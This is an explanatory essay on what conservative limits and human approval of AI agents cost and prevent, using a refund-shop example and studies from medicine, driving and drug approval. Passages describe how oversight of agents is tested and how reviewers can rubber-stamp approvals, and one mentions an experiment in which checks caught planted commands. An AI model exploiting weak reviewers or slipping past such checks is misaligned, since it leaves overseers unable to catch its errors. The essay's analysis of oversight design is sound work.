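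A first test can use just 11 planted errors. If clerks catch all 11, the shop can be 95% confident that they catch more than 75% of errors like those. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, since an obvious error, such as a $9,000 refund on a $40 parcel, would test very little. Some should come late in a shift, when attention is likely to be lowest. Clerks who know about the test may look more carefully, which is useful as long as the shop keeps testing.

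Hsu and colleagues would also check the approval log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers appear to accept proposals reflexively, they would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself, even if its settings require human approval. Their paper is a working draft and doesn't report a trial of these tests. Quick approvals are also hard to interpret, because they may mean that the agent is very good or that reviewers aren't paying attention.

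If the clerks miss too many planted errors, the shop can change what they see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a display that shows what a pending action would cause, given everything the agent has already done. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who saw the same evidence in a log, but the study was too small to be sure that the difference in unsafe approvals was real. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action.

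Warnings on doubtful cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half of the AI's recommendations contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate the AI had been on a benchmark, along with a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation based on three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, give or take about 6 points. The benefit would probably be smaller if there were fewer errors to find.

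If clerks still catch too few errors after such changes, the shop should rely on a limit such as a $50 cap on refunds, which reduces the loss from an error even when no one notices it.

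## What do conservative limits cost in productivity?

A limit on an automated system can reduce an organisation's productivity in three ways. People spend time checking the system's work, the system leaves undone some tasks it could have handled, and benefits arrive later than they might have. The refund shop could find the time spent checking in its own records, but it could estimate the effect of the delay only by forecasting how the year would have gone without the limit.

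| Cost | At the refund shop | How the shop could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | Approving 10,000 refunds a year at $3 each takes $30,000 of clerks' time | Approval logs and pay records |
| Tasks left undone | If 3,000 refunds exceed a $50 cap, clerks do $12,000 of work that the agent could have done | Counting the refunds is easy, but their value depends on how many the agent would have got wrong |
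| Delay | Starting the approved pilot a year late gives up an expected $13,800 | Only with a forecast |

Leaving tasks undone can save money if the agent would have made too many errors. On those 3,000 refunds, an agent with a 1% error rate would have earned the shop $6,000, while one with a 4% error rate would have lost it $12,000. The shop could run the agent in shadow mode on the larger refunds to estimate its error rate.

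### Why checking becomes the expensive part

As AI gets cheaper, checking makes up more of the cost of using it. Suppose a clerk's time costs $4.50 per refund and the agent costs 50 cents to run, which gives the $4 saving. With a $3 check, the shop pays $3.50 per refund. If the agent's running cost falls by 90%, to 5 cents, the total falls by only 13%, to $3.05.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In simplified form, their model gives each task two costs:

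cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show up, which is milliseconds for a compiler error but years for a venture capital investment. The cost to automate keeps falling because computing power and knowledge keep growing. The cost to verify depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly. A more experienced checker works faster, but that saves money only if their pay rises less than their speed does.

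A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person, but it can afford to verify the result only when the check is worth more than it costs. As automation gets cheaper, firms face more tasks that an agent could do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. A conservative limit leaves those tasks undone, so the limit costs more as agents get cheaper.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to run their agents unchecked, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm. The refund shop bears its own losses, so it pays for checks once the error rate is above 1.5%. If it could pass half of each $200 loss on to its suppliers, it would pay for checks only above 3%. Catalini and colleagues also predict a shortage of people who can check agents' work, because agents are taking over the routine work that used to give beginners their experience.

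Part of the conclusion follows from how the model defines verification. Any check a machine can do, such as a unit test, counts as execution. Verification includes only the checks that still need people, so the model can't show how quickly the cost of checking as a whole falls. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. That risk is real, but in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check caught far more of the commands than people did.

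### Comparing levels of autonomy on the same work

Few studies seem to compare different levels of autonomy on the same work, and most are small. Yan's experiment roughly measured checking time over a simulated day of 18 actions. People who approved every action spent a total of 142 seconds checking. Another group spent 120 seconds checking ten actions after a model let the other eight through.

In Yan's study, people who reviewed only the actions the model sent them saw 44% fewer prompts than people who reviewed every action. They spent only 16% less time checking, because each prompt took them about 12 seconds instead of 8. A firm that halves its approvals may therefore save much less than half of its checking time. The model sent all seven excessive actions to the user, so both groups reviewed every one, and they blocked similar shares of them. People who reviewed every action also refused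 6% of the actions that the task required, compared with 3% in the other group. Yan designed the study mainly to test standing rules, so these differences are only suggestive.

A comparison from programming has a bigger gap. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to work on programming tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone. The students spent 40 minutes with each of two tools. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the programmer does the rest. OpenHands, a coding agent, edits files and runs programs by itself.

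Participants solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent. Including the agent's working time, the total was 27.9 minutes, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there" during the wait. An employer therefore gains only if programmers do something useful in the meantime.

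In this case, less autonomy meant more work and more failures. But the two tools also differed in ability, and the times come from only about five successful solutions with Copilot and twelve with the agent. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since surpassed. A small majority of participants also said they understood Copilot's output better, which matters if someone has to maintain the code later.

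*HiLSVA* (2026) compared three levels of autonomy in a system that turns scientific data into images. Average time rose with each increase in user involvement, but not by enough to rule out chance. When users could choose the level for the last task, seven of the twelve chose full autonomy. This is better evidence of what they found convenient than of how many errors they would have caught.

### Breast screening

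The largest studies come from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. Three programmes have given AI different roles. The Swedish programme, *MASAI*, was a randomised trial of 105,934 women. The Danish and Swedish figures below on detection and false alarms come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Programme | Role of the AI | Radiologists' workload | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | False alarms |
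|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Assists radiologists' reading | 33.5% lower | 8.2, up from 7.0 | 1.63%, down from 2.39% |
| Sweden (MASAI) | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the images | 44% lower | 6.1, compared with 5.1 | 1.5% in both groups |
| Córdoba, Spain | Passes low-risk images as normal with no human reading | 63.6% lower | 7.3, compared with 6.3 | Recalls 14.8% higher |

In the Swedish trial, checking less saved a lot of time with no sign of extra missed cancers. The AI sent about 90% of the images to a single radiologist, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in workload. A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers a programme missed, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, those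 diagnosed between screenings. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The results are still compatible with 18% more interval cancers with AI, just inside the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance.

The Spanish programme went further, with radiologists reading only about a third of the images, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. They saved more time than the Swedish radiologists but called more women back for further tests, and the increase was too large to meet the trial's standard for recalls. The extra appointments offset some of the saved reading time, and the recalls also cause worry.

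According to the abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, detection and recalls both rose with standard digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers, both stayed stable while workload fell by 65.5%. A screening service that uses tomosynthesis might therefore give up more by requiring a person to read every image.

The three programmes can't show how much another step in autonomy would save. Each compared AI with ordinary reading rather than with another level of AI autonomy, and they took place in different countries with different patients and radiologists.

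Comparisons with unassisted work are more useful for estimating how much productivity a ban would sacrifice. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps administrators set the rules for who may log in to company systems. With the agent, administrators were 48% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 43% faster. A company that kept the agent switched off would give up those gains. The trial didn't compare levels of oversight, so it doesn't show how much a company would lose by requiring approval.

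### Waiting for safer cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives the United States might lose by waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect instead of allowing them once they are slightly safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined.

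| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | By 2060 | By 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 22,000 lives a year on average and late release about 19,000, so most of the difference in total lives saved comes from the 20 extra years. Early release would save very few lives in the first of those years. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if 1% of driving switched to cars that were 10% safer, about 37 fewer people would die each year.

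The benefit of early release therefore depends on how much the cars improve afterward. In the early-release scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and Kalra and Groves reason that the cars improve faster when they drive more. A long delay would postpone that improvement. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly with small test fleets, early release would save fewer extra lives.

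Waiting didn't save lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures, though in some it made little difference. But all 500 come from one model, so they are not 500 separate pieces of evidence. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model doesn't predict how quickly driverless cars will spread or improve. It calculates the consequences of assumptions that users supply.

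Adoption has been much slower than in the early-release scenario. Consumers could not buy a fully driverless car in 2020. Waymo, which runs its own taxis, now covers about 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive. Caution doesn't explain the whole gap. If nobody could build a driverless car for the public in 2020 that was 10% safer than a human driver, a rule against selling one would not have changed the number of deaths.

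The assumption about safety has held up better, since Waymo's cars crash much less often overall than human drivers do. However, Waymo achieved this with its own fleet on mapped city roads, which is closer to a narrow task scope than to either of RAND's scenarios. Its record can't show whether selling self-driving cars to the public in 2020 would have improved them faster.

Kalra did not recommend releasing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly better than human drivers. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would, so the right time was probably somewhere in between. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had not influenced the report.

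### Two kinds of error in approving drugs

Drug regulators face the same trade-off, but theirs is easier to calculate. They can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). Under the usual threshold, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. With a trial of the same size, a stricter threshold would stop more ineffective drugs but also reject more effective ones.

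Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the approval threshold that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective treatments and rejecting effective ones. They weighted the two errors using US data on the burden of each disease.

| Disease | Usual threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9–27.8% |
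| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2–1.5% |

For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold for approving a drug is about ten times as lenient as the usual one, because patients who are dying and have no good treatment lose a great deal when a regulator rejects a useful drug. The usual threshold is too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. A fixed standard of evidence is therefore too cautious for some decisions and too lax for others.

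The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on an earlier version of this research, points out that newspapers can name the people a bad drug killed, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". This gives a regulator a reason to be too cautious. The commentary's subtitle calls the FDA "far too conservative", but the result for prostate cancer shows that this isn't true of every disease.

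The 95% confidence level in the refund shop's tests is also a convention, and it suits some tasks better than others. When an error costs $200, the shop loses five times as much per case by wrongly trusting a bad agent as by needlessly checking a good one. With a $50 cap, letting the agent act alone is better than requiring approval at any error rate below 6%, so the shop can accept a much greater risk of promoting an agent with a 4% error rate.

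### Does caution explain weak returns from AI?

If firms are giving up large gains by limiting their AI too tightly, the loss might show up in their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. In it, 37% attributed at least some operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, but 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

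Caution may be one reason for this gap. If there is a deployment overhang, as Anthropic claims, firms could get more from the models they already have. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, says that anyone who fears being liable "is just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, worry about having to pay when a rogue agent buys something a customer doesn't want.

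The same article gives other explanations. Executives said they might have to redesign entire workflows to benefit from AI, and one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* cites Accenture's finding that changes to firms' processes lag behind their use of AI. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

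Some projects may fail because firms are not careful enough. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), the Gartner analyst Anushree Verma blames failed pilots on unclear business value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. A pilot with a few users can run under informal supervision, but a wider release needs proper security rules and compliance checks. A firm that has to add these late may cancel the project, and an observer could wrongly blame the cancellation on excessive caution.

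The share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the overall share of firms reporting a profit from AI stayed flat. This is only weak evidence against the view that caution is holding profits back, because profits may take longer to appear and a firm can use many agents while tightly controlling each one.

The most successful firms seem to use AI both more boldly and more carefully than others. In McKinsey's survey, 92 respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person needs to check AI output. About three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Tinkoff and colleagues can't say how much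 any one of these practices contributed to that success.

Surveys that compare earnings at cautious and less cautious firms can't isolate the effect of caution, because firms don't choose their limits at random. Suppose one shop has an agent that errs in 1% of refunds and lets it work alone, earning $2 a case. Another shop has an agent that errs in 4% and requires approval for its refunds, earning $1 a case. A survey would show that the cautious shop earns half as much, but if that shop dropped its checks, it would go from earning $1 a case to losing $4.

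Disappointing results can also lead to tighter limits, rather than result from them. And a company's official policy may be a poor guide to how its staff work. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), differences between developers accounted for about 29% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave coding agents, compared with about 2% for differences between types of task. Two firms with the same rules could therefore supervise their agents very differently.

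The refund shop could get a better answer than McKinsey's survey provides by randomly assigning half of its late-parcel refunds to the agent working alone and half to the agent with a clerk's approval. It would then audit both groups and compare their costs, including wrong refunds. The survey covers a whole company's profit, which also depends on prices, competitors and the weather.

### Fewer agents, better results

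Some firms report that they did better after narrowing what their agents do. Salesforce, a software company, cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits (Lazzaro, 2026, *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*). Its senior vice president Andy White said the company had "chased too much all at once". Kyndryl, a technology services firm, stopped counting its agents and began looking at whole business processes.

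The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose narrow uses for agents from the start. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and suited agents' strengths, and it is now introducing them in about ten areas. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. These invoices are complicated because prices depend on the by-products in each load. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

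A narrow task also makes savings easier to measure. Verma told ITPro that general-purpose assistants often don't produce a measurable return, whereas a tool for one workflow can. A company that gives everyone an assistant for drafting emails may never find out how employees used the time they saved, but Freeport-McMoRan can compare what it costs to process an invoice before and after introducing its tool.

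These accounts come from the companies themselves, and Salesforce sells the kind of agents it uses. Lazzaro also chose firms that had ranked highly for their use of agents, so firms that narrowed their plans and still lost money were less likely to appear. The examples support a narrow task scope more than a low autonomy ceiling, because a firm can focus on one kind of invoice and still let its agent process most of those invoices alone. They also suggest that firms can gain from a narrow scope even when they choose it for reasons other than safety.

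### Losses avoided

Productivity figures usually count the cost of a limit but not the losses it prevents. Suppose the refund agent errs in 4% of 10,000 cases and clerks catch 90% of the errors. They stop 360 wrong refunds, which saves the shop $72,000. The accounts show the $30,000 in wages for checking but not the $72,000, because that money never left the shop.

The shop can estimate part of this figure by recording the value of every refund that a clerk rejects. It would have to check a sample of those rejections, since refusing a customer who deserved a refund doesn't prevent a loss. It could then compare the result with the cost of the clerks' time, instead of treating that time as pure overhead.

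A rare disaster is harder to include. The unreviewed trial of 500 refunds carried a 3% chance that the shop would lose its payment account, so the account would very likely have stayed open without the checks. A manager looking back at the approved pilot would see the wages paid for 500 checks but no sign of any loss they had prevented.

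## How can caution keep the evidence from arriving?

A tight limit set because evidence is missing can prevent that evidence from being collected. If the refund agent never handles damaged goods, the shop gets no results that could show the agent handles them well. The shop has no record of the losses the limit prevents, and it may also have no record of the gains it gives up.

The economist Joshua Gans models this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). "Jagged" means an AI can be excellent at one task and confidently wrong at another that looks almost the same.

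### A bridge with uneven spans

In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them from the nearest of these points on either side. Its error variance, the expected square of its error, is zero at a known point and highest halfway between two neighboring ones. Over a gap of length X, this variance averages X/6.

Using the AI for a task is worth

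1 − (error variance ÷ stakes)

compared with zero for not using it. The stakes number runs the opposite way from everyday speech, because a high number means that errors are cheap or easy to catch.

A user who cannot see where the gaps are has to use the AI for everything or for nothing. This user should adopt it only if the stakes number is at least the average error variance. If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average error variance is 1/(3λ). Doubling the number of known points therefore halves the minimum stakes number at which adoption makes sense.

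Gans uses a bridge to show that people can easily calculate the wrong average. Its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, and long spans sag more than short ones. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, and so experiences an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker's safety limit is 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe.

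In the payoff formula, a 6-metre limit corresponds to a stakes number of 1 (6/6). With the same figures as before, the AI gains an average of 0.67 per task in short gaps and loses 0.33 in long ones. A user who relies on it everywhere loses 0.13 per task, although a benchmark that gave each gap equal weight would show a gain of 0.17. A user who could tell the gaps apart and used the AI only in the short ones would gain 0.13 per task.

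It is correct here not to use the AI in every area, but banning it entirely wastes the areas where it works well. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

The model's prediction of how often users meet long gaps depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. If developers collect more training data on common tasks, users may meet those gaps less often than predicted.

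### The abstention trap

Users can learn where the AI is reliable by checking its work. In Gans's model, each check changes the user's estimate of the error on that task and on similar ones. A cautious user then delegates a task only if

estimated error + √β × uncertainty ≤ stakes

where β is higher for a user who wants to be surer. The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound.

The refund shop could apply this rule to error rates, with its 2% break-even rate as the limit and √β set to 2. Suppose it has checked only late parcels. It judges lost parcels partly by their similarity to late ones and has only a rough guess about damaged goods.

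| Kind of refund | Estimated error rate | Uncertainty | Upper bound | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 1.0% | 0.4 points | 1.8% | Agent |
| Lost parcels | 1.2% | 0.5 points | 2.2% | Clerks |
| Damaged goods | 1.2% | 1.0 point | 3.2% | Clerks |

All three estimates are below 2%, so a shop that went by them alone would give the agent all three kinds. The cautious rule gives it only late parcels, so from now on the shop will get results only for those.

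Suppose an update cuts the agent's error rate on damaged goods to 0.3%. The shop has no results on damaged goods, so its upper bound stays at 3.2% and the clerks keep the work. Gans calls this an abstention trap.

His exact result compares two possible updates. They perform identically on every task close enough to the user's past checks for those checks to be informative, but one is better on tasks further away. The user will hold the same beliefs and delegate the same tasks under both updates until they first try one of those more distant tasks. If they never do, they gain nothing from the extra improvement.

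This result requires that users get feedback only on tasks they delegate, that each outcome is informative only about tasks within a fixed distance of the one tried, and that users carry their old beliefs over to the new version. Users must also be pessimistic about unfamiliar tasks, since optimists would try them and learn whether the AI can do them. Gans also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything. Real updates sometimes do, so a shop that keeps its old limits after an update may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

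The trap is weaker for tasks similar to those the user already delegates. Suppose the update also makes the agent 0.6 points better on late parcels than the shop expected, and the shop applies half of any such difference to its estimate for lost parcels. The shop's upper bound for lost parcels then falls by at least 0.3 points on average, to 1.9%, and the shop gives the agent that work too. The shop can add similar tasks this way, one at a time, but it may never reach damaged goods.

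A user willing to test the AI deliberately can learn faster by always checking the task they are least sure about. Gans proves that after t checks, the largest remaining variance in the user's beliefs is at most

4 × noise × γ ÷ (t − t₀)

Here "noise" is the variance of a single check, and t₀ is the number of checks needed to bring the largest variance down to that level. γ is the most that could be learned about the whole range of tasks from t checks. It grows slowly for a narrow workflow with standard forms and quickly for open-ended work, where the user may need far more checks. The formula guarantees a minimum pace of learning and allows a faster one, although Gans calls it a speed limit.

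Caution can also preserve the human skill the shop needs in order to learn. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people whose skill changes as they delegate. In the model, people who cut back on AI faster when their independent work turns out better end up highly skilled from a wider range of starting points. Clerks who still decide damaged-goods claims should be better able to judge the agent's attempts at them.

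### Exploring without falling far below the baseline

A shop can get the missing evidence only by trying things that might go badly. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) worked out how to do this while limiting the loss. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any point.

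The constraint, which must hold after every round t, is

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average reward from the usual option and α is the share the company is willing to risk, 0.1 in this case. The surplus above the required minimum is a budget for exploration. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It calculates the range of average rewards that is compatible with the results so far for each option.
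2. It picks the option whose range has the highest top end.
3. It works out, using the low end of each range, whether trying that option could use up the budget.
4. It tries the option if the budget is large enough. Otherwise it uses the usual option, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

The safety constraint increases *regret*, Wu and colleagues' measure of the reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. With K alternatives and n rounds, an ordinary algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √(nKL), where L is a term that rises very slowly with n. The constraint adds an amount proportional to KL/(αμ₀), so halving α, the share at risk, doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues also prove that, apart from the factor L, no algorithm can avoid this extra regret in the worst case.

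A simpler plan is for the company to stick to the usual option until it has saved enough to cover any later losses, and then explore freely. That plan multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it. If α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5, the multiplier is 20. Exploring a little from early on therefore leads to much less regret than a long period of caution followed by free experimentation.

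The refund shop could treat prior approval as its usual option. If clerks catch every error, approval earns $1 a case, so a 10% tolerance requires the shop to average at least 90 cents a case. Until the shop can rule out a 4% error rate for the agent, it has to assume that each unreviewed refund loses $4. Against that minimum, each approved refund adds 10 cents to the budget and each unreviewed one uses up $4.90, so the shop can allow one unreviewed refund for every 49 approved ones.

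Over 10,000 refunds, that would mean 200 unreviewed cases, at an expected cost of at most $1,000. The shop could explore faster as good results came in. If it tolerated no loss, its budget would stay at zero and it would never explore.

This method controls only average losses, so a shop that stays within its budget could still lose its payment account because of one bad refund. It is also harder to apply when an action changes what happens later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that in such cases going back to the usual policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, and that a learner cannot guarantee it will never do worse than the baseline.

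The biggest practical obstacle is that many organisations don't know μ₀, their baseline reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) starts by assuming that the company knows it. Wu and colleagues show that the algorithm can estimate the baseline as it runs, and in their simulations this made little difference to performance. But their algorithm is given the reward each time it uses the usual option. The refund shop doesn't know how many refunds its clerks get wrong, so it can't calculate 90% of its baseline reward until someone audits their work.

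### When results arrive and nothing happens

Organisations can also fail to act on evidence they already have. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler reminder to pay a fine. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested versions in 27% of cases.

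The trial results made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had a clear benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. A much stronger predictor was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial.

| Message in the trial | Trials | Adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an existing message | 21 | 67% |
| Created a new message | 52 | 12% |

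DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so it only has to change the wording. When a trial created a new letter, nobody had the job of sending it again after the trial ended. As a result, the cities got only about a third of the improvement that adopting every effective version would have brought.

With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate effect of evidence on adoption. The researchers didn't assign new and existing messages at random, although the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city. Letters are also much simpler than AI agents, but that makes the result more worrying, since a city that doesn't adopt a cheap and effective letter may find it even harder to act on a successful AI pilot.

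Surveys suggest that some AI pilots last a long time. Zapier, which sells automation software, reports that 38% of the leaders it surveyed had been evaluating a pilot for more than a year. That figure refers to each leader's longest-running pilot, so a typical one may be much shorter. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 25% of more than 3,200 leaders said they had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. The other firms were not necessarily too cautious, because some experiments deserve to fail.

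### Blame for accidents but not for delay

A manager may have personal reasons to keep a pilot going. The shop gains $1 a case by promoting a good refund agent and loses $5 by promoting a bad one, so it should promote the agent once it is more than 83% sure that the agent is good. But the manager may take all the blame for a bad promotion and get only part of the credit for a good one.

| Manager's share of the credit | How sure the manager must be |
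|---|---|
| All | 83% |
| Half | 91% |
| One tenth | 98% |
| None | Never sure enough |

More evidence helps the manager in the middle two rows, but the one who gets no credit will always want another month of data.

Managers sometimes protect themselves by passing over the option they think is best for their organisation. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration about these *defensive decisions*. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive, and 80% reported at least one such decision among the 10.

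Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for its causes instead of someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and both measures came from the same questionnaire, so it can't show that blame caused the defensive decisions. *Coping with uncertainty* (2025) provides better evidence of cause. In its experiment, 315 managers responded to workplace scenarios, and they chose defensively more often when the team was an unsafe place to admit mistakes and its leader also lacked authenticity.

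Neither study was about AI, and defensive decisions don't always favour delay. Artinger and colleagues point out that such decisions can also lead to excessive risk, as when a manager buys an overpriced investment because everyone else is buying it. If a chief executive has promised investors an AI rollout, the safest choice for a manager may be to approve an agent that isn't ready.

### Ways to restart learning

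*Shadow mode* is the most direct way out of the abstention trap, because the shop gets results on tasks it hasn't delegated. After each update, it could have the agent propose decisions on a sample of every kind of refund, including damaged goods. Someone still has to judge those proposals. If the shop only compares them with the clerks' decisions, it will count the agent as wrong whenever the agent is right and the clerk isn't. The shop also can't learn from shadow mode how customers or fraudsters would respond to the agent's decisions.

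A small *exploration budget* can provide some of that information. The shop might let the agent issue 200 refunds without review, cap each at $50, and audit them all soon afterwards. Two hundred cases spread over ten kinds of refund would show little about each kind, so the shop should start with the kinds the agent is closest to handling well enough. But fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles 200 refunds and target one that handles 10,000. The audit will also miss errors too rare to appear in 200 cases.

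Setting a pass mark in advance, such as no more than 12 errors in 1,000 cases, makes it harder for a manager to keep asking for more data, but it won't help if the shop measures the wrong thing. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* warns that a pilot can show that an agent completes a task without showing who owns its output or what happens to exceptions. So the shop should also test whether a clerk picks up the cases the agent can't settle.

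A pass mark doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the result, either. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees rated stronger evidence among the least useful options and put more weight on leaders making adoption a priority. The shop could make adoption more likely by running the pilot in the clerks' normal refund queue, so that promotion means changing a setting instead of building a new process.

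An *expiry date* brings the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The shop has to choose carefully what happens if nobody decides, because automatic promotion would reward people for ignoring bad results, and automatic closure would let a manager end a good pilot by doing nothing. A better rule would keep prior approval in place and require a named manager to promote the agent, end the pilot or extend it once for a stated number of cases. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had an end date but no pass marks, and the AI was still in its first phase when the 12 months ran out.

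A deadline can't reveal whether the agent is ready, so the shop should set the date late enough to collect the cases it needs.

The manager's written decision could also include the expected cost of waiting. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a year and the manager is 95% sure that the agent is good, each extra month of prior approval costs about $580. If the manager is only 70% sure, promoting the agent would lose money on average, so waiting costs nothing.
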